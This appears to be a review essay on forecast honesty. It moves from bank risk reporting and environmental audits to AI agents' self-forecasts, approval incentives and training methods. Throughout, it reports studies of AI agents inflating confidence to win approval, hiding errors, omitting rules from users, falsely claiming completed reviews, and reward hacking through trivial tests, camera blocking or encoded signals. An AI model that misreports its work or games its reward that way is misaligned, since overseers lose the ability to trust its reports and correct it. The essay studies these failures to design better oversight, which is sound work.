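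The count also ignores the size of each loss, although supervisors may take it into account. For a bank that reported $50 million, a loss of $51 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exception. The probabilities assume that each day's result is independent of the others, but in a crisis exceptions cluster. And 250 days are far too few to test a forecast of the loss a bank should expect once in ten years.

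A bank that understates its risk can also hold less capital today and face the penalty months later, if at all. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked for signs of understatement at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Taking more risk should not by itself produce more exceptions (days when losses exceed the reported value-at-risk), because an honest bank would report a higher value-at-risk. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, against an average of 0.54. The paper estimates that such a bank was understating its value-at-risk by about 20%.

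If a bank did that all year, it would probably leave the green zone. But if it did it for one difficult quarter and reported accurately the rest of the year, it would expect only about four exceptions and have roughly a one in three chance of reaching five.

Another possible explanation is that the banks that lost equity in the financial crisis also had the worst models. Begley and colleagues address this by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters could still stay in the green zone, so it has a strong reason to be careful. One that already has four will probably end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. Banks with up to three exceptions averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. However, the second group has only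 24 observations, and a bank with a poor model would tend to have many exceptions both before and after. The difference persisted among banks closer to the boundary, which makes poor models a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

The problem is hard to detect when markets are calm. From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, well below the 0.63 expected from an accurate model, so anyone checking the models in 2006 would have thought them too cautious. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52.

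### Environmental predictions that nobody can check

A bank has to record a trading loss, but side effects often go unrecorded unless someone decides in advance to measure them. Before approving a large project, many countries require an environmental impact statement, in which the developer or a public agency predicts the effects on water, wildlife, noise levels and so on. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several researchers compared these predictions with what had happened.

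Ron Bisset examined four British developments whose environmental impact statements contained 791 predictions. He could check only 77, of which 57 were probably accurate. The other 90% were too vague to check, or nobody had collected the necessary data. Paul Culhane's 1987 audit of 239 forecasts from 29 American statements had a similar result. Fewer than a third clearly matched the outcome, but few were clearly wrong, partly because most were imprecise.

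Ralf Buckley's 1991 national audit for Australia covered only testable numerical predictions. Their average accuracy, a measure of how close the predicted size of an effect was to the actual size, was 44%. Accuracy was lower where the effect turned out worse than predicted (33%) than in the other cases (53%). None of these audits can distinguish deliberate understatement from honest uncertainty about rivers and wildlife, and projects with good monitoring may not be typical.

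An AI agent's plan can be just as hard to check. If the agent predicts "minimal impact on other services", almost any outcome short of a breakdown will fit. The prediction "The billing service will respond no more than 5% slower over the next week" can be proved wrong, provided that the company recorded response times before and after the change. Who takes the measurements also matters, as an experiment with pollution auditors in India found.

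A company that penalises agents only when their predictions prove wrong will encourage vague predictions. An agent that forecasts a 5% slowdown and causes 8% would be penalised, while one that promises "minimal impact" and causes the same 8% would not.

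## How well AI agents forecast their own work

An AI agent's forecast can be wrong because the agent is bad at predicting its own work, or because approval depends on the number it gives. Most experiments test only the first possibility. Researchers ask an agent for a forecast when nothing depends on the answer, then let it do the task and compare the forecast with the result. Few have tested the second possibility, which requires asking the same agent the same question with and without something to gain, much as the German study compared banks' estimates.

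### Forecasts of cost

The cost of running an agent depends mostly on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could forecast how many tokens they would need for 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems in open-source software. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each agent could read the code and run preliminary commands before forecasting. The researchers compared each forecast with the agent's average token use over four attempts at the same task.

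The models' forecasts correlated only weakly with the number of tokens they actually used. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models also underestimated their token use, especially for input tokens, which make up most of the cost because an agent rereads its growing record of the work at every step. Actual input reached millions of tokens on some tasks, while the forecasts stayed much lower.

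As with the transport projects, a standard correction would fix the average but leave many individual forecasts far off. Some of that error is unavoidable because an agent's most expensive attempt at a task typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest. The same migration might cost $27 on one attempt and $54 on another. Averaging four attempts removes some of this noise, but the forecasts still did poorly.

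Forecasting can also use a lot of tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to forecast their token use and chance of success on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The models based their forecasts on a written description of each task.

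| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Every model underestimated its token use, but the size of the error is unclear. Fradkin and Krishnan report a median ratio of forecast to actual tokens of 0.02. At that ratio, a job forecast to cost $40 would cost $2,000. The ratios in the table range from 0.03 to 0.67, which suggest a smaller error. They calculated the table's actual token counts from dollar costs, which may explain the difference. The models also did the tasks in a setup that let them test and revise their work over many turns, which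 a model asked about "one attempt" may not have expected.

### Forecasts of success

The success forecasts in the same table are wrong in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro overstated its chances by 12 percentage points, while the other five models understated theirs, GPT-5.2 by 17. By Brier score, only the two Claude models did better than they would have by quoting the overall success rate for every task. (Showing the models their own past results improved the forecasts.)

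Fradkin and Krishnan also simulated auctions that used these forecasts to assign work. They converted each forecast into the model's break-even price, given a $2 penalty for failure, and compared it with a buyer's limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Excluding the small cost of tokens, GPT-5.2's 63% forecast gives a price of $1.16, which no buyer would pay, whereas its actual success rate would have justified $0.48. Gemini's 93% forecast gives a price of $0.15. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both models solved 81% of the tasks. An engineer who chose between the two by their forecasts would also wrongly favor Gemini.

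On harder tasks, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that every model they tested greatly overestimated its chance of success. They took 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about a hundred lines across four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and then another copy estimated the chance of success. The researchers collected these estimates under three conditions. In the first, the estimating copy saw the task and could read the original code, as an agent writing a plan would. In the second, it also saw the finished changes. In the third, the researchers told it to look for bugs in those changes before estimating. The estimating copy could not run the code in any condition.

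| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work made little difference to the GPT and Claude estimates, and it didn't help any of the three models tell successes from failures. Before the work, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time for GPT, 53% for Gemini and 64% for Claude, where guessing would give 50%. Afterwards the figures were 58%, 51% and 55%. The drops are within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but there is no sign of improvement. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer.

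Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced their overestimates but did not always help them distinguish changes that worked from changes that failed. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for those that failed, so subtracting a constant would have worked about as well. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude by 8 and 16. This suggests that Gemini and Claude found real faults, though the sample is too small to be sure. The researchers tried this prompt only on finished changes, and a plan gives a reviewer much less to find fault with.

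On 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Asking all three would therefore not have protected an approver from wrong forecasts.

Three of the models, or close relatives of them, appear in both studies. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 81% on the easier tasks to 27% on the harder ones, but its stated chance of success fell only from 77% to 64%. Gemini's success rate fell from 81% to 22%, while its stated chance of success rose from 93% to 99%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and setups differed, but it suggests that stated confidence barely responds to difficulty. The same agent can look underconfident on routine work and far too confident on hard work, so a good record on small fixes is weak evidence that its forecast for a difficult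 migration will be accurate.

### Results from newer models

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of the models were overconfident. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the last, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

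*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) also found that more capable models forecast their success more accurately. It tested agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, all three gave lower forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the overestimates grew by two or three points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

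The largest gap between forecast and actual success rates for a recent frontier model comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After the researchers removed problems that already had solutions or were badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because the model listed only problems for which its forecasts were high.

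Its forecasts still helped to rank the problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). That ranking could help a mathematician decide which problems to try first, but an engineer who approves only plans with more than an 80% chance of success needs more, because a ranking does not show whether a plan meets that threshold.

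Other recent experiments also found overestimates. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast financial returns and estimated the chance that each would beat a simple benchmark. When they reported a positive finding, agents using the commercial language models Opus, Sol and Terra gave average chances of 59%, 69% and 66%, but the actual rates were 41%, 48% and 35%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but at the end they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

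Developers can train agents to forecast better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks, with rewards that included a Brier-type score for its stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 42 points to under 12. The agent learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such training might therefore help an engineer decide whether to use an agent for a migration, but it would be less useful for choosing between five plans for it.

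### Do agents shade forecasts to win work?

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 in simulated money for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly what their own forecasts justified, but the forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. A model could accept any contract regardless of its forecast, so it had nothing to gain by exaggerating its chances of success.

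*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a case where an agent does gain by exaggerating. In its model, a user has one task in each of two rounds, and completing a task is worth 1 to the user. The user can do the task alone and be certain to succeed, but the effort offsets 0.5 of that value. Alternatively, the user can pay an agent 0.1 to attempt it. The agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. Only the agent knows which kind it has, and it reports either high or low confidence.

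Delegating an easy task brings the user an average of 0.75, and delegating a hard one brings 0.05, compared with 0.5 for doing the task alone. Delegating breaks even when the agent has a 60% chance of success, so the user wants to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. The agent earns its fee of 0.1 whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones send whichever report they expect to earn them more in fees. The user does not know which kind of agent this is or how often its tasks are easy, and sees whether it succeeds only after delegating.

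In the second round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so if the user delegates on high reports, it always sends one. In the first round, it has to consider its reputation. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest in that round. The user will then take a high report as proof that the task is easy, and will attribute any failure to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence and collect the fee without hurting its reputation for honesty. Arghal and colleagues prove that, for this reason, honest reporting by every agent is never an equilibrium, a situation in which each side is doing the best it can given what the other does.

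Once the user expects some exaggeration, the agent can lose the user's trust if it fails. An agent that exaggerates on a hard task gains one fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next. If it values the present fee at more than 85% of the next one, it always exaggerates. If it is more patient, it exaggerates only some of the time. An agent whose reputation is strong enough to keep the user's trust after a failure always exaggerates, however patient it is. Agents may also understate their confidence, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

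Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. They told it the true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. Over about 4,000 trials with varying reputations and weights on the two fees, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had only a 15% chance of completing. It also reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, where that was the honest report.

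The prompt described the model as "strategic", said that its report need not match the truth and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model will misreport its odds when its instructions reward this, but not that it would do so unprompted. The rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. The model exaggerated 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that an agent should always exaggerate because it values the present fee highly. The researchers' analysis suggests that it held back because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. When its own payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

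A second experiment used real maths questions, so the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered each question once normally and once as a strategic agent in the game. In the normal setting, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. In the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 points to 19.2. Only about a third of that increase came from higher stated confidence, so the doubled gap overstates how much the model inflated its stated confidence. The rest came from more wrong answers, which the researchers could not fully explain.

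Its reports also became less informative. In the normal setting, the model was on average 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. In the game, the difference was 13.9 points, and the model reported complete certainty more than half the time.

Arghal and colleagues calculated how the 56% rate would affect a user who takes reports at face value. In the first experiment, the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If an agent has equal numbers of each and exaggerates on 56% of the hard ones, the losses cancel out the gains. Across mixtures of honest and strategic agents, they estimate that such a user would lose 68% of the benefit they would have had from honest agents. A user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated would still lose about 48%, because they couldn't tell a true high report from a false one. These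 calculations assume an idealised user and strategic agents that always exaggerate in the second round.

The proof applies to any agent that seeks fees in a game of this kind. The experiments cover only one open-weight model from 2025. They show that a language model can respond to such an incentive, but not how common this is among other models or how large the effect is in products. Coding agents aren't usually told to maximise fees. The maths experiment comes closest to the test that approvers need, but to repeat it with agents in ordinary use, researchers would have to drop the instruction to be strategic and change only whether approval depends on the forecast.

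### What agents leave out before asking for confirmation

An agent can mislead an approver about side effects simply by not mentioning them. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The shop's system could cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another agent asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and the customer agreed.

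Both agents used GPT-4o, but the second had to write private notes before each step. Li and colleagues tested the effect of such notes on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. More private reasoning did not reliably lead agents to tell customers more, and it often lowered the success rate. Compared with successful conversations about the same task, failed ones were most often missing a correction of a customer's mistake or a rule that limited what the customer could do.

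To test whether these omissions caused the failures, the researchers took 214 failed conversations with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, added the missing information to the agent's last request for a decision before it first changed anything, and let the conversation continue. Where the agent's first change had been wrong, adding the information corrected it 12% of the time, compared with 6% when the message was made longer without that information. The final outcome hardly differed, with 20% of conversations ending in success when the information was added and 19% when the message was only made longer. So the omissions led to some wrong decisions, but correcting them rarely saved the whole task. Because the agents had nothing to gain by keeping customers uninformed, the omissions are a failure to communicate rather than evidence of shading.

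Agents also sometimes go ahead without raising doubts they could have raised. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search showed one reservation but reported two matches. Of 36 older agents, 23 went ahead in more than half their runs. When the search showed both reservations, only six did. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled without asking.

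The researchers also ran a version on 13 of the earlier agents in which the agent could undo its action, so it could reasonably act first and tell the user about the doubt afterwards. Twelve of the 13 acted in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. The researchers did not run this version on the three newer models, so those models' caution before acting does not show how much they would disclose afterwards.

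## What training on human approval does to forecasts

The language model in the Confidence Game exaggerated when its prompt told it to maximise its fees. Training can produce the same exaggeration without that instruction. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. If reviewers prefer plans with favourable forecasts, the model will write more of them.

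### How approved plans teach higher forecasts

Suppose a developer trains the migration agent in rounds. In each round the agent writes many plans for the same migration, which has a 75% chance of success. Reviewers approve some of the plans, and the developer trains the agent to imitate only those.

At first the agent's forecasts scatter evenly around the truth. One plan in five states a 55% chance of success, three in five state 75%, and one in five states 95%. Some reviewers are more cautious than others, so together they approve 20% of the plans that state 55%, 50% of those that state 75% and 80% of those that state 95%. Out of 100 plans, they approve 4 that state 55%, 30 that state 75% and 16 that state 95%. The agent now learns from these 50 approved plans, and 32% of them state 95%, up from 20% of the plans it wrote.

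| Rounds of training | Plans stating 55% | Plans stating 75% | Plans stating 95% | Average forecast | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 60% | 32% | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 1% | 42% | 57% | 86% | 67% |
| 5 | under 1% | 22% | 78% | 91% | 73% |
| 10 | under 1% | 3% | 97% | 94% | 79% |

After ten rounds, the migration still succeeds 75% of the time. The wording of plans can drift just as the figures do. If reviewers approve plans described as "low risk" more often than plans that list what could go wrong, the agent will write fewer of those lists.

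Rewarding only the approved plans that also succeed would not help here. This migration succeeds three times in four regardless of the number in the plan, so the extra condition removes a quarter of the approved plans from each group and leaves the proportions unchanged. Such a reward can teach the agent to write better plans, but to improve the forecasts, the developer has to compare them with the results.

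### When the reward also includes accuracy

Lovén and colleagues studied training that does make this comparison. Their Behavioral Credibility Trilemma concerns an agent that should choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and act without a person stopping it. They prove that no agent can fully achieve all three if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the most useful action is a migration with a 75% chance of success, the agent can report honestly and be refused, overstate its chances and go ahead, or propose something safer, such as moving only the archived records, and honestly report a 90% chance.

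The proof is short, because an honest forecast of 75% can't pass a threshold of 80%. In practice, it matters more which of the three goals training sacrifices. Lovén and colleagues address that with an argument about policy gradients, which are training methods that try slightly different outputs and shift the model towards the ones that earned more reward.

Suppose the agent's forecasts for the 75% migration follow a bell curve centred on 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Forecasts of 70% and 80% carry the same expected accuracy penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't shift the average. But only the 80% forecast wins approval, so training raises the average. The accuracy penalty counters this more strongly as the average rises. If the reward for approval is 1% of the maximum accuracy penalty and the spread stays fixed, the average settles at about 79%. The agent then wins approval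 41% of the time, compared with 16% when its forecasts were centred on the true probability.

This argument depends on the shape of the scatter. Lovén and colleagues prove it for the Brier score and a class of symmetric curves that includes the bell curve. They also give an example in which training pushes forecasts down because the bell curve is cut off at 0% and 100%. With a sharp threshold, training can also fail to find an exaggeration that would be rewarded. An agent whose forecasts cluster tightly around 50% would almost never write 80% by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce. A language model choosing between "80%" and "95%" may not follow a symmetric curve, so the proof identifies a pressure on its forecasts but doesn't guarantee the result.

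Their experiment tested selection instead of training. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B wrote up to 32 answers to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and programming questions, and a formula picked one per question. The formula penalised each answer's Brier loss and added a bonus if the answer's confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

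A single answer per question had an average Brier loss of about 0.55. Picking the best of 32 answers with no bonus cut the loss to 0.27, an effect of 1.31 standard deviations. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the loss rose to 0.39, an increase of 41% and an effect of 1.10 standard deviations. Confidence also bunched just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. With a 70% threshold, selection raised the share of answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% from 19% to 66% on questions that the model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. All five of the study's predictions held for this model and for two others, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, although the researchers had revised two of the tests from their original specification.

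The bunching is weak evidence about real agents because the formula explicitly rewards answers above the threshold. The study's largest effect, 5.35 standard deviations, is also misleading. It is the difference in overconfidence between questions below and above the threshold, and that difference was even larger (6.47) when the researchers picked answers at random, so it mostly reflects the model's existing overconfidence on hard questions. The researchers also calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer, rather than using forecasts it wrote down, because in an earlier version the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers.

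### Feedback from people who cannot see everything

Reviewers can reward a false impression without favouring high numbers. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that runs into an error while installing software. If it hides the error message, the user sees a clean log. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will prefer that run, and training will then teach the agent to hide errors. They also prove that when training on feedback from people who see only part of what the agent did produces a suboptimal agent, that agent makes its work look better than it is, gives up some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

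Their model leaves out agents that make direct claims to the reviewer about how things are going. A forecast is such a claim, so an approver who relies on one may be easier to mislead than the reviewers in the model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested for this problem with real people and reported that, after RLHF, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers (the false positive rate) rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that may account for much of this result. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. Lang and colleagues' theory does not depend on that study, but the 24% and 18% figures are no longer good evidence of the size of the effect.

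In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to write sales pitches that won more simulated customers. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Like a plan, a sales pitch makes claims about something the reader hasn't yet tried.

### Waiting for the outcome before giving feedback

If reviewers reward optimism because they can't see how things will turn out, one remedy is to show them the outcome before they give a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. The customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the assistant can see which products have it.

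One assistant was trained on ratings given as soon as the conversation ended. The rater had to guess whether the purchase would work out, and the assistant's claims influenced that guess. For the other assistant, a separate model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw the result before judging the conversation. The simulation did not depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating the product's qualities did not improve the simulated result. A language model acted as the rater during training.

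Liang and colleagues then tested the two assistants on 200 participants, with 100 using each. They scored each choice 0 if the participant bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
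| Participants' rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would not have known that one assistant was leading customers into bad purchases. An approver who judges plans only in advance has the same problem.

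This is the best evidence here that the timing of feedback affects honesty, but the task was simple. Participants chose from a few prepared questions, and one product feature determined whether the purchase succeeded. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. A simulator also can't correct errors that it shares with the agent. If it doesn't include the reporting job that locks the customer table at 2:00 a.m., it will show the migration succeeding and reward the forecast of 95%.

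### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

Showing outcomes to reviewers creates a different danger if the agent can manipulate those outcomes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first step with the reward from the second. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, because neither step would have earned the reward alone.

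Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), breaks the link between the steps:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** reward for a step = immediate reward + all later rewards.
- **MONA:** reward for a step = immediate reward + an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be.

In MONA, the overseer considers a step's likely consequences when rewarding it, but what actually happens later never changes that reward. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

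Another of their tests is a simple game in which the agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Those results used an ideal overseer. In Heath's small pilot with a trained model as the overseer, the best version also avoided cheating but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, probably because the pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million.

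If MONA were applied to plan approval, it would reward the migration agent for how good its plan looks in advance and ignore how the migration went. The agent would then have no incentive to propose measuring downtime with a monitor that it later switches off. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way can still gain by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. An inflated forecast does this in a single step, so MONA does not prevent it. The ten rounds of training in the first table work much like MONA, since reviewers judge every plan in advance and the results never affect the reward.

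MONA can still work when the overseer makes random mistakes. In the camera game, the agent could still learn to do well when the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's predictions. A reviewer who is too easily impressed by high forecasts is a bigger problem, because this reviewer's mistakes all favour the same kind of plan, and the agent will learn through training to propose it.

### Choosing between outcomes and foresight

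The two approaches conflict directly. Liang and colleagues want reviewers to see outcomes, while Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight, combined with other methods for catching single-step tricks, will be safer for future superhuman models. (They do not recommend MONA for current systems.)

Their own evidence comes from a loan task. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. In one version, they rewarded the rewrite based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite, and the frozen copy picked up the signal. Reward hacking returned because the approval depended on an outcome.

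I think the two sets of results are compatible, because they differ in what the agent could influence.

The shopping assistant could not change a television's resolution, so the outcome exposed its false claims. The loan model could influence the decision through its summary. A migration agent probably can't alter the cloud provider's bill, which will reveal whether its cost forecast was too low, but it may be able to edit the log that records downtime. Outcome feedback is therefore safer when someone else keeps the measurements. Even then, an agent that forecast a cost of $40 could skip the final checks to stay within that amount.

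If reviewers don't see outcomes, however, their mistakes persist. The reviewers in the first table approve 80% of the plans with a stated 95% chance of success, and they never learn that these plans succeed only 75% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct the overseer's approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the task personally. In the least safe, approval is based on a replay of what really happened. One intermediate option is for the overseer to consult a better predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

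A developer could also let reviewers study how earlier plans turned out, without using any plan's result to reward that same plan. Reviewers who learned that plans given a 95% chance of success usually succeed about 75% of the time could mark down later forecasts. This would correct some of the reviewers' errors and give the agent less reason to manipulate a particular result, though an agent trained over many rounds might still gain by influencing the record of past results.

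### False claims about finished work

Current agents often make their completed work sound better than it was, as one would expect if training rewarded the appearance of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that each require an agent to review a collection of files. The study tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, over a total of 1,140 runs, and compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

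Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Together, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, with rates by model ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

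Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate a report lower if it admits a gap than if it claims completeness. They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training o3 on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

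These results are only indirect evidence about forecasts. An agent reporting on finished work has a record of what it did, so a false claim contradicts information it already has. An agent forecasting a 95% chance of success has no such record and may simply be wrong. The agents in OverclaimBench weren't asking for permission to do anything, so the results can't show whether needing approval would have changed their claims. OverclaimBench also used tasks designed to make incomplete reviews likely, so its rates may not apply to ordinary work.

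A more direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with approval counting towards the reward for only one. Researchers could then ask both to forecast the chance of success for the same new plans, with nothing depending on the answer. If the copy trained on approval gave higher forecasts for plans that succeeded no more often, training on approval would have made it more optimistic even when a higher forecast earned no reward.

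## Scoring and payment rules that reward honest forecasts

If rewarding approval teaches an agent to make its forecasts too optimistic, a second reward or penalty might cancel the effect. Economists and computer scientists have devised several rules that give the highest reward for honest forecasts. They designed most of these rules for human experts who are paid money, so applying them to an AI agent requires a different kind of reward.

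The most direct substitute is the reward a developer uses in training. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, quadrupling the reward's weight on accuracy halves the largest exaggeration that benefits the agent, from 0.3 to 0.15 for the search index. The same change would make the migration manageable, with an approval threshold of 0.95.

A company that rents a model usually can't change its training, but it can cut the agent's budget of tokens or money after a bad forecast, or require approval for more of its actions. These penalties work only if the agent's behaviour responds to them, perhaps because training rewarded finishing tasks and a larger budget helps the agent do that. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that an approver can't charge an agent that has no budget and whose reward was fixed in training.

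### Charging for approval

Suppose, as before, that the agent values approval of a search index at 9% of the heaviest accuracy penalty. The developer now applies the Brier score to every forecast and subtracts the same 9% whenever the engineer approves a plan. Approval then brings the agent no net gain, so only accuracy affects its choice, and the honest forecast is best. The engineer can lower the threshold from 0.7 to the true break-even chance of 0.4, and the on-call team can use every forecast without adjusting it.

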